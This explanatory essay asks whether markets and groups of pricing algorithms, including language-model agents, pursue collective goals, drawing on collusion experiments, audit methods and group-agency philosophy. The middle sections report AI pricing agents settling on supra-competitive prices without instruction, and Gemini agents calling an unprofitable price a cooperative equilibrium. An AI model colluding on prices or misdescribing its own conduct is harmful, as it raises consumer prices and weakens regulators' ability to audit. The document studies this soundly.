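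The estimate of zero is lower than our ticket company model predicts, because the company made up half of its lost fee even when buyers ignored the fee completely. However, the estimate is uncertain enough that a half is still possible. Perhaps cardholders compared interest rates carefully, so a bank that raised its rate would have lost too many borrowers. The Act also limited interest increases on existing debts, which partly blocked the most obvious other way to recover the lost money. But that limit cannot explain why rates on new accounts did not change.

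People who believe in collective goals also need to explain why the fees did not return at eight large banks, which had detailed customer records and a trade association to speak for them, and so seemed well placed to pursue an aim together. If the return of the fees would have counted as evidence of a shared goal, their failure to return should count against one. A believer could answer that German petrol stations have a shared goal and these banks never did, but should have said so before the results were known.

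The study might have missed other ways the banks recovered the lost income. If they had raised interest on business and consumer cards by the same amount, the gap between the two would not have changed, so the comparison would not have shown the increase. They could also have raised charges on current accounts. Agarwal and colleagues looked for increases in other income from credit cards, such as the fees that shops pay, and found none. They also doubted that the banks were keeping interest low to avoid further regulation, because the industry's main lobby group was publicly claiming that the Act had raised interest.

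A later American rule had an intermediate result. Congress required a cap on the fees that shops' banks pay on debit card purchases, and a study cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that the banks receiving them made up about 30 per cent of the revenue they lost. Several American cities, starting with San Francisco in 2024, have also restricted programs that recommend rents to competing landlords, but there seems to be no published estimate of how these restrictions affected rents. Studies of what happened when landlords adopted such software can't substitute for one, because landlords who stop using it may keep the rents they have already set.

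### What data would a test for a shared goal have needed?

These studies tested whether a rule had worked, and none was designed to detect a collective goal. For their purpose, it makes little difference whether the firms were acting separately or together. A test for a shared goal would have had to check whether any firm gave up some of its own profit to bring the outcome back.

An economist who knew how many litres each German station sold and what its fuel cost could estimate whether a station that kept its price up after noon would have earned more by cutting it. To rule out fear of retaliation, the economist would also need to know how quickly neighbouring stations would have matched the cut. A comparison with stations just across the border would help separate the effect of the rule from that of the war, but it wouldn't show what the stations were aiming at.

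The dark pools would be easier to investigate. An investigator with records of individual orders, including the names of the investors and venues, could check whether a pool began to refuse profitable trades as a share approached 8 per cent. If one did, the next question would be whether it was protecting its own business or whether other pools had paid it to refuse them. The same records would show whether the investors who left the pools were the ones who moved to the auctions.

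For credit cards, the most useful figures would show each bank separately and cover all its products. Some banks probably relied on fees much more than others. A bank that had charged very few, like the café that never added a card charge, would have lost little when the rules changed. If it raised its interest rates by more than its rivals' rates gave it reason to, the extra increase would be hard to explain by its own losses. Even then, the economist would have to estimate what the bank would have done if it cared only about itself, because a real market can't be rerun the way pricing software can in a laboratory.

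## Do coordinating pricing algorithms have a shared goal?

Researchers can investigate what keeps a price high by stopping a pricing program, changing one thing and running it again. Several teams have done this with programs that each set prices for one firm. Pairs of these programs often end up charging well above the competitive price, and in some experiments the price recovers after something lowers it.

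Coordination like that of the two petrol stations facing each other across a road can also make a price recover in this way, so the recovery alone doesn't show that the two algorithms have a shared goal.

### When does it pay to keep the price up?

Most of these experiments use versions of the same small artificial market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to supply, and in each round 100 customers choose one of the products or buy nothing. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) calculates two benchmark prices for this market. Both firms charge 1.473 in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, while one owner of both firms would charge 1.925.

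By the same formulas, each firm earns 22.3 a round at the Nash price and 33.7 at the single owner's price. If one firm stays at 1.925, the other can earn 41.2 by cutting its price to about 1.66.

Suppose that any cut starts a price war in which both firms charge 1.473 for ever. A firm that cuts gains 7.5 once and then loses 11.4 in every later round. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which measures how much the firm values next round's profit compared with this round's. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 10 next round is worth 9 now. The firm does at least as well by staying in if

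33.7/(1 − δ) ≥ 41.2 + 22.3δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is the value of earning 33.7 in every round, and the right side is the value of one high-profit round followed by the price war. The condition holds when δ is at least about 0.4.

Even if the price war lasts only one round before both firms return to 1.925, a price cut is still unprofitable as long as δ is at least about two-thirds. The threat is believable because neither firm could earn more during the war by changing its price from 1.473 while the other stayed there.

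The rival's profit doesn't appear in the condition, so a firm can meet it without any interest in the group. But patient firms could sustain many prices between 1.473 and 1.925, and the condition doesn't determine which one they will choose. If the pair is pursuing joint profit, we would expect a single price, 1.925.

### Programs that learned to punish

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed that simple programs can learn to make such threats by trial and error. The programs used *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table of how much profit each action is likely to bring in the long run. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, ran the same method with fifteen possible prices for each firm. Each program remembers only the last round's two prices, so it can face 225 situations. After every round it updates one entry in its table:

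new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit this round + δ × best value next round).

At first the program picks prices at random. It does so less and less often, and after a million rounds it nearly always picks the price with the highest value in its table.

Nobody tells these programs to punish a rival, but they may learn to. An experimenter can check by forcing one trained program to undercut for a round and watching what both do next. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that Calvano's programs learned to punish a departure from the high price and then return to that price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) adds that the punishment fades over several rounds. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes two copies of a simple learning program that learned to answer a price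 cut with a far larger one.

So the high price persists in Nagel's sense, because the programs compensate for a disturbance. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's reruns help to show why. They measured profit on a scale from 0 at the Nash price to 1 at the single owner's price, and varied the discount factor:

| Discount factor (δ) | Average position between Nash profit (0) and single owner's profit (1) |
|---|---|
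| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 |

Threats should work better when the future matters more, and profits do rise with the discount factor δ. A single owner in this market would charge 1.925 however patient it was, because that price brings in the most joint profit in every round. The table therefore fits coordination better than a joint-profit goal, although δ also affects how the programs learn, which might explain part of the rise.

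Eschenbaum and Meylahn also took programs that had trained with different partners and paired them with each other. The average score fell from 0.65 to 0.14. The programs had fitted their strategies so closely to their old partners that high prices mostly collapsed with new ones. A growers' cooperative can keep its target while individual growers come and go, but these pairs could not. (The programs could no longer learn, so the test doesn't show whether they would have rebuilt the high price with more practice.)

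### Do language models keep prices high to avoid a price war?

Q-learning needs a lot of practice, so it is hard to use in a real shop. Fish and colleagues therefore used large language models, mainly GPT-4, to set prices. In each round, an agent received past prices, its own sales and profit, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. They didn't suggest collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was also a program, and the agents could not send each other messages.

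Each run lasted 300 rounds. As Garra reports, Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with each of two prompts, which differed only in a few lines. In the *profitability prompt*, they told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profit. In the *undercutting prompt*, they mentioned risky or aggressive pricing and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both prompts led to prices above the Nash price. With the profitability prompt, the two firms' total profit came close to what a single owner would earn, and some prices were higher than a single owner would charge.

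The agents' notes often mentioned price wars, especially with the profitability prompt. These notes might be commentary that doesn't affect the price. To test this, Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier point in a finished run and replaced an agent's notes with text from other runs that recommended avoiding a price war. The agent then chose a price again, and the new prices were substantially higher. This is good evidence that the text affects the price, and a comparable test on a human manager is impossible.

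It doesn't show that a price cut would have started a price war. Fish and colleagues also estimated how much an agent's price depended on its competitor's price in the previous round. With the profitability prompt, if the competitor had charged 10 cents less, the agent charged about 1 cent less. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about a fifth of a cent, and the evidence for it was weak. Responses this small would hardly deter a cut. But these estimates describe ordinary price movements, and an agent might respond much more strongly to a deep cut. The agents may also have overestimated what a cut would cost them, and kept their prices up for that reason.

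The evidence from newer models is mixed. Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2, but the consultancy Keystone found no sustained collusion in a small test with GPT-4o and o3-mini. Its o3-mini agents took 500 to 700 rounds to reach the competitive price, so a 300-round experiment would have ended before then.

### What happens when the payoffs change?

Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. With the profitability prompt, 76 per cent of 21 runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the single owner's price. With the undercutting prompt, 29 per cent ended above the Nash price.

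Garra then tried three ways of bringing prices down:

- A warning in the prompt told the agents that an antitrust regulator was watching the market and that sustained high prices might bring penalties. Nothing else changed.
- Expected damages reduced the profit that an agent saw if it kept its price above the Nash level. Nobody told the agents about the formula.
- An added competitor picked a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 in every round. It made no attempt to undercut the others.

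The table shows average prices over the last 50 rounds, with seven runs for each combination of prompt and treatment. The single owner's price under damages is calculated from Garra's formula, assuming that the owner keeps one price permanently.

| Treatment | Profitability prompt | Undercutting prompt | Nash price | Single owner's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 | 1.925 |
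| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 | 1.925 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 | about 1.65 |
| Added competitor | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.389 | 1.563 |

With the profitability prompt and no treatment, all seven runs ended above the Nash price. Six did after the warning, three under damages and none with the added competitor.

The payoff changes that brought the high prices down would also have led a single owner of both firms to lower them, so the fall in prices doesn't show that the agents had no shared goal. Suppose that both agents hold their prices at 1.925. Each overcharges its customers by about 16.5 a round, and the accumulated damages settle at 1.5 times that, or about 24.7. Under the formula, the chance of detection is 66 per cent, so the expected penalty is 16.3. Each firm's profit falls from 33.7 to 17.4 a round, which is less than the 22.3 it would earn in a price war. The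 threat of a price war can therefore no longer keep the firms at 1.925, however patient they are, and an owner of both would abandon that price too.

The sizes of the price drops don't settle the question either. With the profitability prompt, the average price fell by 0.22 under damages, while a single owner's price would have fallen by about 0.27. With the added competitor, it fell by about 0.4, compared with 0.36 for a single owner. Firms already charging the Nash price would hardly have changed their prices in either case, but these agents had started well above it.

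The price levels are more informative. Under damages, the agents ended up much nearer to the Nash price than to the single owner's price of 1.65. That counts somewhat against a joint-profit goal, though seven runs of one model are a small sample and the agents had not been charging the single owner's price before damages either. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to change each firm's own incentives without changing the joint profit from any set of prices.

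The last row fits neither explanation, because below the Nash price each agent could have earned more by raising its own price, and the pair could have earned more by raising both. Garra suggests that the extra competitor may have created excessive competitive pressure. The undercutting prompt had already led to prices below the Nash level without any treatment, so we shouldn't assume that these agents were good at maximising anything.

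The idea that retaliation kept prices high also has a problem. Garra found that agents with the undercutting prompt responded more strongly to their competitor's last price, yet charged less. If the high prices had depended on quick retaliation, we would expect the agents that responded more strongly to charge more.

### High prices without threats

Lee put four firms in a similar market and gave each one the cheapest model from one of four AI companies. With four firms, the Nash price is 1.33, and a single owner of all four would charge 2.05. When all four firms used Claude, they earned on average 79 per cent of the extra profit available between those two prices, and when all four used Gemini they earned 72 per cent.

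After the first 30 rounds, however, these models rarely punished undercutting. When a competitor began undercutting them, Claude agents lowered their price in the next round only 18 per cent of the time, and Gemini agents 22 per cent. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round, and it could keep earning more than its share if its rivals rarely responded. But Lee counted any undercut of at least a cent, so these percentages don't show how the agents would respond to a deep cut.

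In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, where every agent had started. Each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned at the Nash price. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable, cooperative equilibrium. A group pursuing joint profit would have lowered the price to 2.05, and an agent pursuing its own profit would have undercut the others. Lee limited the models' reasoning as far as the providers allowed, so the agents might have chosen more profitable prices if they could have reasoned more. Still, agents may describe their pricing as cooperative when it helps no one, including themselves.

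Gemini agents opened at 3.00 in all 220 cases, whoever their competitors were. In markets with two kinds of model, they helped to keep prices high but earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek agents they faced, which settled a few cents below them. Because the Gemini agents opened at the same price against every competitor, their lower earnings don't show that they were giving up profit for the group.

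Pricing programs can end up charging more than the competitive price even if they never use competitors' prices as data. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study firms that fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, then charge the price that the curve predicts will be most profitable.

Suppose that two ice-cream vans on a beach have different owners and no costs. Each van sells

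100 − 20p + 10r

cones a day, where *p* is its own price in dollars and *r* is the other van's price. The Nash price is about $3.33. Now suppose that the two prices have always gone up and down together. Whenever an owner adds a dollar, the van loses 20 customers but gains 10 from the other van, which has also raised its price. The sales record shows a loss of only 10. A program that knows nothing about the other van concludes that it sells 100 − 10p cones and charges $5, which is what a single owner would charge.

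Each van earns $250 a day when both charge $5. Either could earn $281 by cutting its price to $3.75, but its program can't detect that from the data. Neither program threatens the other or has any information about the other's profit.

Baek and colleagues showed that independent pricing programs can move their prices together without any link between them. Each firm begins by trying random prices, independently of the others. If all the firms try similar prices on the same side of the Nash price, they then adjust in the same direction, which leaves a lasting correlation in their records. When they all start from the same average price, with very little variation and a long time to adjust, they end at the single owner's price if that average was below the Nash price or above the single owner's price. If the average was between the two, it stays where it is. Simulations based on the rental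 market around Boston also produced prices above the competitive level.

These high prices can also recover from a disturbance. Suppose someone forced one van to charge $3.75 for a day after years of trading. One more day's sales would barely change the fitted demand curve, so the next morning the van's program would go back to roughly $5. The other van would not have reacted at all, but an investigator who watched only the first van's price would miss this and could easily mistake the recovery for a return to an agreed price.

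Mistakes of this kind may not last. Wu and Zeevi (2026) show in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* that sellers who ignore one another end up at the competitive price if they keep experimenting with prices enough. With too little experimentation, the outcome varies from run to run and can be close to either benchmark. A seller who does take the others' prices into account earns more than those who don't, whereas a well-informed seller has no reason to leave a price held up by threats.

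So requiring sellers to use programs that cannot make threats would not guarantee competitive prices. The computer scientist Aaron Roth, who co-wrote a paper on the problem, told Quanta Magazine that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out".

### Can an auditor read a goal from a strategy?

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) divides the experiments into those where programs learn strategies such as retaliation and those where they make statistical mistakes. Hartline describes an audit that flags both using only market data. For each price a seller has charged, the auditor estimates how much more the seller would have earned by charging some other fixed price whenever it charged that one. If these missed gains shrink towards zero over time, Hartline counts the seller as competitive.

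The ice-cream vans would fail the audit, because each passes up a gain of $31 a day. Two firms held at a price of 1.925 by fear of a price war would also fail, since each passes up 7.5 a round. They would pass up the same amount if a single owner set both prices, so the audit can't distinguish the two cases. It can also miss a high price when the auditor doesn't know the sellers' costs. For example, if each cone cost $2.50 to make, $5 would be the competitive price.

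Finding that the programs' prices carry useful information about one another is also not enough to show a shared goal. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that a broad class of learning programs cannot in general avoid setting such prices, even when they learn to compete. A rule against all prices that carry this information would therefore also catch competitive programs.

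In Eschenbaum and Meylahn's audit, the auditor freezes both programs, works out what each would charge after every possible pair of last prices, and draws an arrow from each pair to the next. In a simple competitive market, every arrow leads straight to the low price. When threats sustain a high price, most arrows lead first to a pair of low prices and only then back to the high one. In the most profitable pairs of trained Q-learning programs, almost every path back to the high price typically passed through a single pair of prices.

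This kind of audit can reveal a threat that the programs never carry out in normal trading. But it misses strategies that punish a price cut forever, because the high price never returns. Eschenbaum and Meylahn also warn that the audit cannot identify agreement or intent.

The path back to the high price, however, is evidence about goals. If a single owner controlled both firms and a fault lowered one price for a round, the owner would have no reason to start a price war, since a round at the Nash price would earn the two firms 44.6 instead of about 67.5. It would correct the fault and return both prices straight to 1.925, whatever the starting prices. So when programs take a costly detour through low prices, they look less like one owner and more like separate firms that have to discourage each other from cutting prices.

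A group with a goal might still punish its members. A growers' cooperative could fine a grower who sells outside the season's plan to deter others from leaving the plan, even if collecting the fine cost the cooperative more than the sale had. If we saw only the fine and the return to the plan, we couldn't tell whether the growers shared a goal or were each trying to avoid a fine.

We can inspect the tables that the Q-learning programs use. The programmer set up each table to estimate one firm's profit. Neither table has an entry for joint profit, although the two together bring the high price back. A language model has no such table to inspect. Its instructions mention only its own firm's profit, but its training may have given it habits that nobody wrote into the instructions, such as Gemini's opening price of 3.00.

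## When does calling a group an agent add to describing its members?

We can say that a stone in a field wants to stay where it is, and nothing the stone does will prove us wrong. If an objective scores 1 for lying still and 0 for moving, the stone maximises it all day. Jørgensen and colleagues point out an even simpler case, an objective that gives every outcome the same score. Any behaviour is a best response to that objective, so everything counts as an agent that pursues it. Calling something an agent in this sense never leads to a false prediction, because it rules out no behaviour.

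Someone who picks a market's objective after seeing its prices will always find one that fits, whether the price returned to its old level, stayed down or doubled. So we need some limit on which objectives count. Some philosophers and computer scientists accept a group as an agent if treating it as one helps to predict what it does. Others look at whether the group has a way of forming views of its own. Biologists who study herds and insect colonies have asked whether the members work for the same end.

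### Does it help to predict the group?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we find out whether something is an agent by trying to treat it as one. He called this taking the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that a thing has beliefs and goals and using them to predict its behaviour. Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* quotes Dennett's criterion that an agent is anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". Stones, volcanoes and the solar system don't meet this criterion, because we can predict them better using physics.

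The stance's usefulness depends partly on what the observer knows. A tourist who assumes that the café street wants its card money back may correctly guess that coffee will cost more next month. An economist who has seen every café's accounts can make the same forecast and also say which cafés will raise prices least.

Jørgensen and colleagues formalize the predictive idea. In their models, every variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that sets its value. A decision-maker's mechanism is its policy. They count a decision-maker as an agent if its policy is a best response to some objective, whatever the other mechanisms are. They call the agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

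A basic thermostat is not a non-trivial agent, because its policy never changes. It turns the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees, so it acts differently on cold and warm days but follows the same policy on both. If an electrician wired it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would go on cooling a cold room. A person who wanted to be warm would soon change their policy, so they count as a non-trivial agent. However, a café owner who adapts their pricing to every change nearby also counts as non-trivial, even under an empty objective that scores all outcomes alike.

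To find out whether one agent can stand in for a group, we would go through these steps:

1. Write a detailed model that includes every member's policy, and a simple model with one agent in place of the group.
2. Say which variables in the detailed model correspond to each variable in the simple one, and how to translate their values.
3. List the interventions that the test should cover, and translate each into a change in the simple model.
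4. Make each change in the detailed model, let the members settle, and translate the result. Then make the translated change in the simple model and solve that. The two models must give the same results with the same probabilities for every intervention on the list, and also when nobody intervenes.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a common machine learning design called *actor-critic*. One program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's objective is accurate predictions, so neither has the reward itself as its objective.

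A restaurant kitchen could work the same way. Suppose a cook wants only the taster's praise, and the taster wants only to predict the diners' scores correctly. If the diners prefer soup to stew, an accurate taster praises the soup and the cook makes soup. If the diners' preferences change, the taster's predictions change, and then the menu does too. The kitchen behaves like a single cook who wants high scores from the diners. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single reward-seeking agent passes the test in the one-step version of the actor-critic design. This is a better case of a collective goal than any market discussed so far, because the joint objective belongs to neither member and isn't the sum of what they want.

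The proof covers changes to the action, to what each action leads to, and to how likely a reward is, but not changes to the critic. If someone bribed the taster to praise the stew, for example, the cook would make stew that nobody liked, and the model with one cook couldn't represent what had happened. So a group may count as one agent for some interventions but not for others.

### Can fixed rules add up to an agent?

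Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its members' policies respond to changes in the other mechanisms. The proof assumes that the simple model distinguishes all the situations the group might be responding to, and that every setting of the simple model corresponds to some setting of the detailed one.

The first assumption keeps us from mistaking a change in circumstances for a change in policy. Suppose a driver always takes an ice-cream van out in sunshine and never in fog. If our records show only whether each day was dry, the van will seem to come out on most dry days in July but on few in November. The driver's policy will seem to have changed, when in fact more of the dry days in November were foggy.

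This result applies to the pricing programs that Eschenbaum and Meylahn froze after training. A frozen pair can still return to a high price after a cut, even though the programs' tables no longer change. As long as we keep track of the last round's prices, the pair can't be a non-trivial agent. The result doesn't rule out a collective agent while the programs are still learning, because their tables then respond to changes in what each price earns.

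### Can one agent stand in for a country?

Jørgensen and colleagues applied the predictive test to a simulated world of five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, perhaps because it comes with cheap power, but total world pollution harms them. The researchers then reduced some citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and the countries voted again.

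The researchers wanted to know whether a model with only five agents, one for each country, would give the same pollution levels. A neural network learned from 1,000 sets of changes how the citizens' new preferences should alter each country's objective. The researchers then tested the model on 500 sets that the network had not seen, and compared its results with a forecast that always gave the original pollution levels.

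| Voting rule | How each country decides | Error with country-agents | Error of the fixed forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the highest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | The country adopts the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
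| Random dictator | One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first rule was bound to do well because it maximises the sum of the citizens' payoffs, which has the same mathematical form as the objective the researchers gave each country. Median voting was not guaranteed to do well, so its result is more informative. Under the random dictator, a different citizen may decide each time, and the citizens' preferences can't be used to predict which one.

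However, the percentages overstate the benefit of modeling countries as agents, because the fixed forecast is a weak baseline. A model that took the citizens' changed preferences into account could probably beat it without including any agents. To show that the country-agents improved the predictions, the researchers would have to compare their model with one that predicts pollution directly from preferences. They present the simulation only as a proof of concept.

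The countries' objectives also don't stay fixed, because the network computes new ones from the citizens' new preferences after every intervention. Under the first voting rule, a country's objective is the sum of its citizens' preferences. A summary like this isn't a collective goal, even though the five-agent model predicts the countries very well.

A group model that passes the test perfectly can't predict anything that the detailed model doesn't, because the test requires the two to agree. Jørgensen and colleagues see the benefit as practical. The detailed model may be too slow to solve, or nobody may know what is in it, and the group model makes it easier to ask how one country would respond to another's policy. A regulator who can't see inside the firms may have good reason to use such a model, even though it would still be a redescription.

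### Does the group form its own views?

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit look at how a group works internally. List requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. A growers' cooperative could meet these requirements through its market reports, its target for the season and its sales office. The cooperative can have a target even if its members disagree bitterly about it.

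List thinks we have provisional grounds for believing in a group agent if we can't explain the group's behaviour without one. In his view, firms and states plausibly meet this condition, but pedestrians on a street do not. Workers who go on strike, or villagers who together provide something they all need, don't meet it either; they act jointly, but the agents are still the individuals. By that standard, two petrol stations that each keep their prices up for fear of a price war are not a group agent.

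A group that votes may also need to form views that most of its members don't hold. Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes three judges who must decide whether to order a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
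| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Two of the three judges reject each ground for a retrial, yet two of the three want a retrial. The majority's positions are therefore inconsistent, even though each judge's are consistent. If the court votes on each ground and bases its decision on the results, it refuses the retrial that most of its judges support. If it votes directly on the retrial, it orders one but can't cite a ground that most of its judges accept. Two courts with identical judges could reach opposite decisions, so we would need to know each court's procedure to predict its decision.

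To stay consistent over time, a group has to let its earlier decisions constrain its later ones, even if its members would now vote differently. List and Pettit think a group that forms and revises its attitudes this way has a mind that we can't reduce, question by question, to its members' attitudes.

Critics reply that this overlooks what the judges do once they understand the procedure. Suppose the court votes on the grounds, and Judge A wants the retrial badly enough to say that the confession was forced. A majority then finds that it was forced, and the court orders the retrial. We need Judge A's motives to explain that decision. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses a court's past decisions to test whether the court had a mind of its own. It compares the influence of reasons that a majority of judges supported with the influence of stated premises that only a minority supported.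 Equal influence would have suggested that the court did have a mind of its own, but the study did not find that the court's attitudes differed from its members' in this way.

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts Manuel Velasquez's argument that companies have intentions only in an "as-if" sense, because intentions literally exist only in conscious minds. A regulator may not need to settle whether he is right. If a cartel's committee sets a price and punishes members who ignore it, the regulator has to deal with the committee either way.

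We can't tell from a returning price whether a market has a procedure for forming views. To apply List and Pettit's test, an investigator would look for meetings, minutes and rules for settling disagreements, and would find none on the café street.

### Do the members share a purpose?

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the biologist George Williams distinguished a herd of fast deer from a fast herd. A herd may outrun wolves because each deer is fast, and each deer is fast because slower ones were more likely to be eaten. The herd's speed is then a by-product of traits that evolved because they helped individual deer. A herd adapted as a whole would be organised for escape in a way that benefits to individual deer couldn't explain. For example, its strongest runners might lead the wolves away from the others at a cost to themselves. Similarly, the fact that each café on a street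 recovers its own money doesn't by itself show that the street acts as a group to recover it.

*Capturing the superorganism* (2009), by Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen, sets out when biologists may treat a group as if it were trying to maximise its own success, as they often do with single animals. Gardner and Grafen concluded that successful groups must replace unsuccessful ones, and that natural selection must have nothing to favour within the group. The second condition is met if the members are genetically identical, or if something completely prevents them from competing with one another. Honeybee workers partly prevent such competition by eating eggs that other workers have laid.

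In a market, firms with a single owner are the closest match to identical members. The two ice-cream vans on a beach have nothing to compete over if one family keeps all the money. Separate firms could get a similar result by pooling their profits and sharing them in fixed proportions. Fear of retaliation aligns firms' interests less fully, because either petrol station would still cut its price tomorrow if it were sure the other would never find out.

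In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha argues that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if its traits contribute to a single overall goal. He calls this general requirement *unity of purpose*. Most of an animal's traits meet it, since they help the animal survive and reproduce. But some genes spread by getting into more than the usual half of a male's sperm, even if this harms the animal, and to that extent the animal's parts work against one another.

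Members can share a purpose completely and still not behave like one agent. Suppose two volunteers run a food bank that can open only when both are there. They feed 100 people if they both come on Mondays and 200 if they both come on Saturdays, and both care only about how many people they feed. If they usually come on Mondays, neither can feed anyone by switching to Saturdays alone, so Monday is a Nash equilibrium. A single manager would always choose Saturday. Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with the same structure to show that two members with one objective can fail their test. The problem disappears if each member assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt.

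### How do the two springs do on these tests?

The two mineral springs show the opposite combination, because they can pass the predictive test without sharing anything. Whatever caps a water authority sets on their output, a single agent that maximised the potential function F within those caps would choose exactly the same outputs as the separate owners.

The two firms fail the other two tests because their owners have no procedure for forming a joint view, and each owner would like the other to sell less. When both firms sell 40 crates a day, each extra crate firm 2 sells costs firm 1 $40.

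F no longer matches the firms' choices when the authority changes one owner's payoffs. If the authority lifts the caps and instead charges firm 1 $30 for each crate it sells, the firms settle at 20 and 50 crates, as they did when the authority limited spring 1 to 20. But F is still highest at 40 crates each, so it predicts no change. To match the new outcome, we have to subtract 30q1 from F.

This repair could be compatible with the group having a goal, since a family that owned both springs would also subtract the charge from its profit without changing its goal. But suppose the authority drops the charge and instead pays firm 1 $30 for each crate that *firm 2* sells. Firm 1 gains from the payment but can't control firm 2's sales, so each owner goes on selling 40 crates, and we have to leave the payment out of F. The family would count the payment, close spring 1 and sell 75 crates from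 spring 2.

So before we can update F, we have to find out who receives each payment and who controls the crates it depends on. By then we have everything we need to predict the owners separately. But we can state the family's goal once, as the total money the family keeps, and then work out what the family will do under either scheme. The growers' cooperative can be even more stable. If the government gives one grower a subsidy, the board may well keep the same target for the season.

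This doesn't count against F in the formal test, because the test allows an intervention on the members to change the group's objective. Jørgensen and colleagues' country-agents relied on the same allowance. Anyone using the test to look for a collective goal would need to add the requirement that the objective stay the same when members' payoffs change, or at least change in a way that can be predicted without examining the members again.

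### Is there information that only the whole group carries?

Researchers can also look for signs of a collective without proposing an objective for it. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl (2025) tested whether a group of language models carried information that no individual member did.

A staircase light, for example, has one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and is on when exactly one switch is up. If we look at one switch, we learn nothing about the light, but if we look at both, we know whether it is on. *Synergy* is information that is available only from the parts together. Two thermometers in the same room mostly give the opposite, *redundancy*, because we can learn the same thing from either one.

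Riedl had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total would swing back and forth past the target, so they did better if they reacted differently from one another.

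Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, he also gave each agent a persona, with an occupation and personality traits. In the third, he gave the agents personas and told them to think about what the other agents might do. He later tried four other models.

One of his measures starts with how well the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next. It then subtracts what each agent's guess predicts on its own:

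score = I(group error now; next group error) − the sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; next group error)

Here I(a; b) is the amount of information a gives about b. A positive score suggests that the group's state carries information that we couldn't get by adding up the information from each member.

After corrections for bias, the typical score was above zero under all three conditions. The evidence comes from the groups taken together, since only about 3.5 per cent of them passed the usual 5 per cent significance test individually, no more than we would expect by chance. The evidence was strongest for the groups that had received only the rules, but those groups showed little sign of coordinating, and Riedl could learn almost nothing about the next error from the guesses of any three agents together.

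In the groups with instructions to think about others, three agents' guesses helped predict the next error. But they predicted it hardly any better than the guesses of the best two, so the agents seem to have stabilised the total mainly through overlapping information. Riedl describes these groups as goal-directed, yet their success rate did not differ significantly from that of the other groups. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but the two together did.

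Riedl warns that synergy is a structural property and doesn't imply sophisticated thought. It can arise in simple systems, such as models of how a disease or a habit spreads. He also tested only one game. Every agent's instructions included the aim of reaching the target, so the groups' success doesn't show that they had a goal beyond the one he gave each member.

Measurements of synergy also depend on what we choose to measure. Suppose that each spring owner tosses a coin every morning and sells either 30 or 50 crates. The price is then $60, $40 or $20. If we measure information in *bits*, where one bit is what we learn from a fair coin toss, knowing one owner's output gives us half a bit about the price, and knowing both gives us 1.5 bits. So at least half a bit comes only from the two together. If we treat what each output reveals as the same information, the synergy rises to a full bit.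 Yet these owners aren't coordinating or even trying to make money. (They would not pass Riedl's tests, which ask about the next round, because today's coin tosses say nothing about tomorrow's.)

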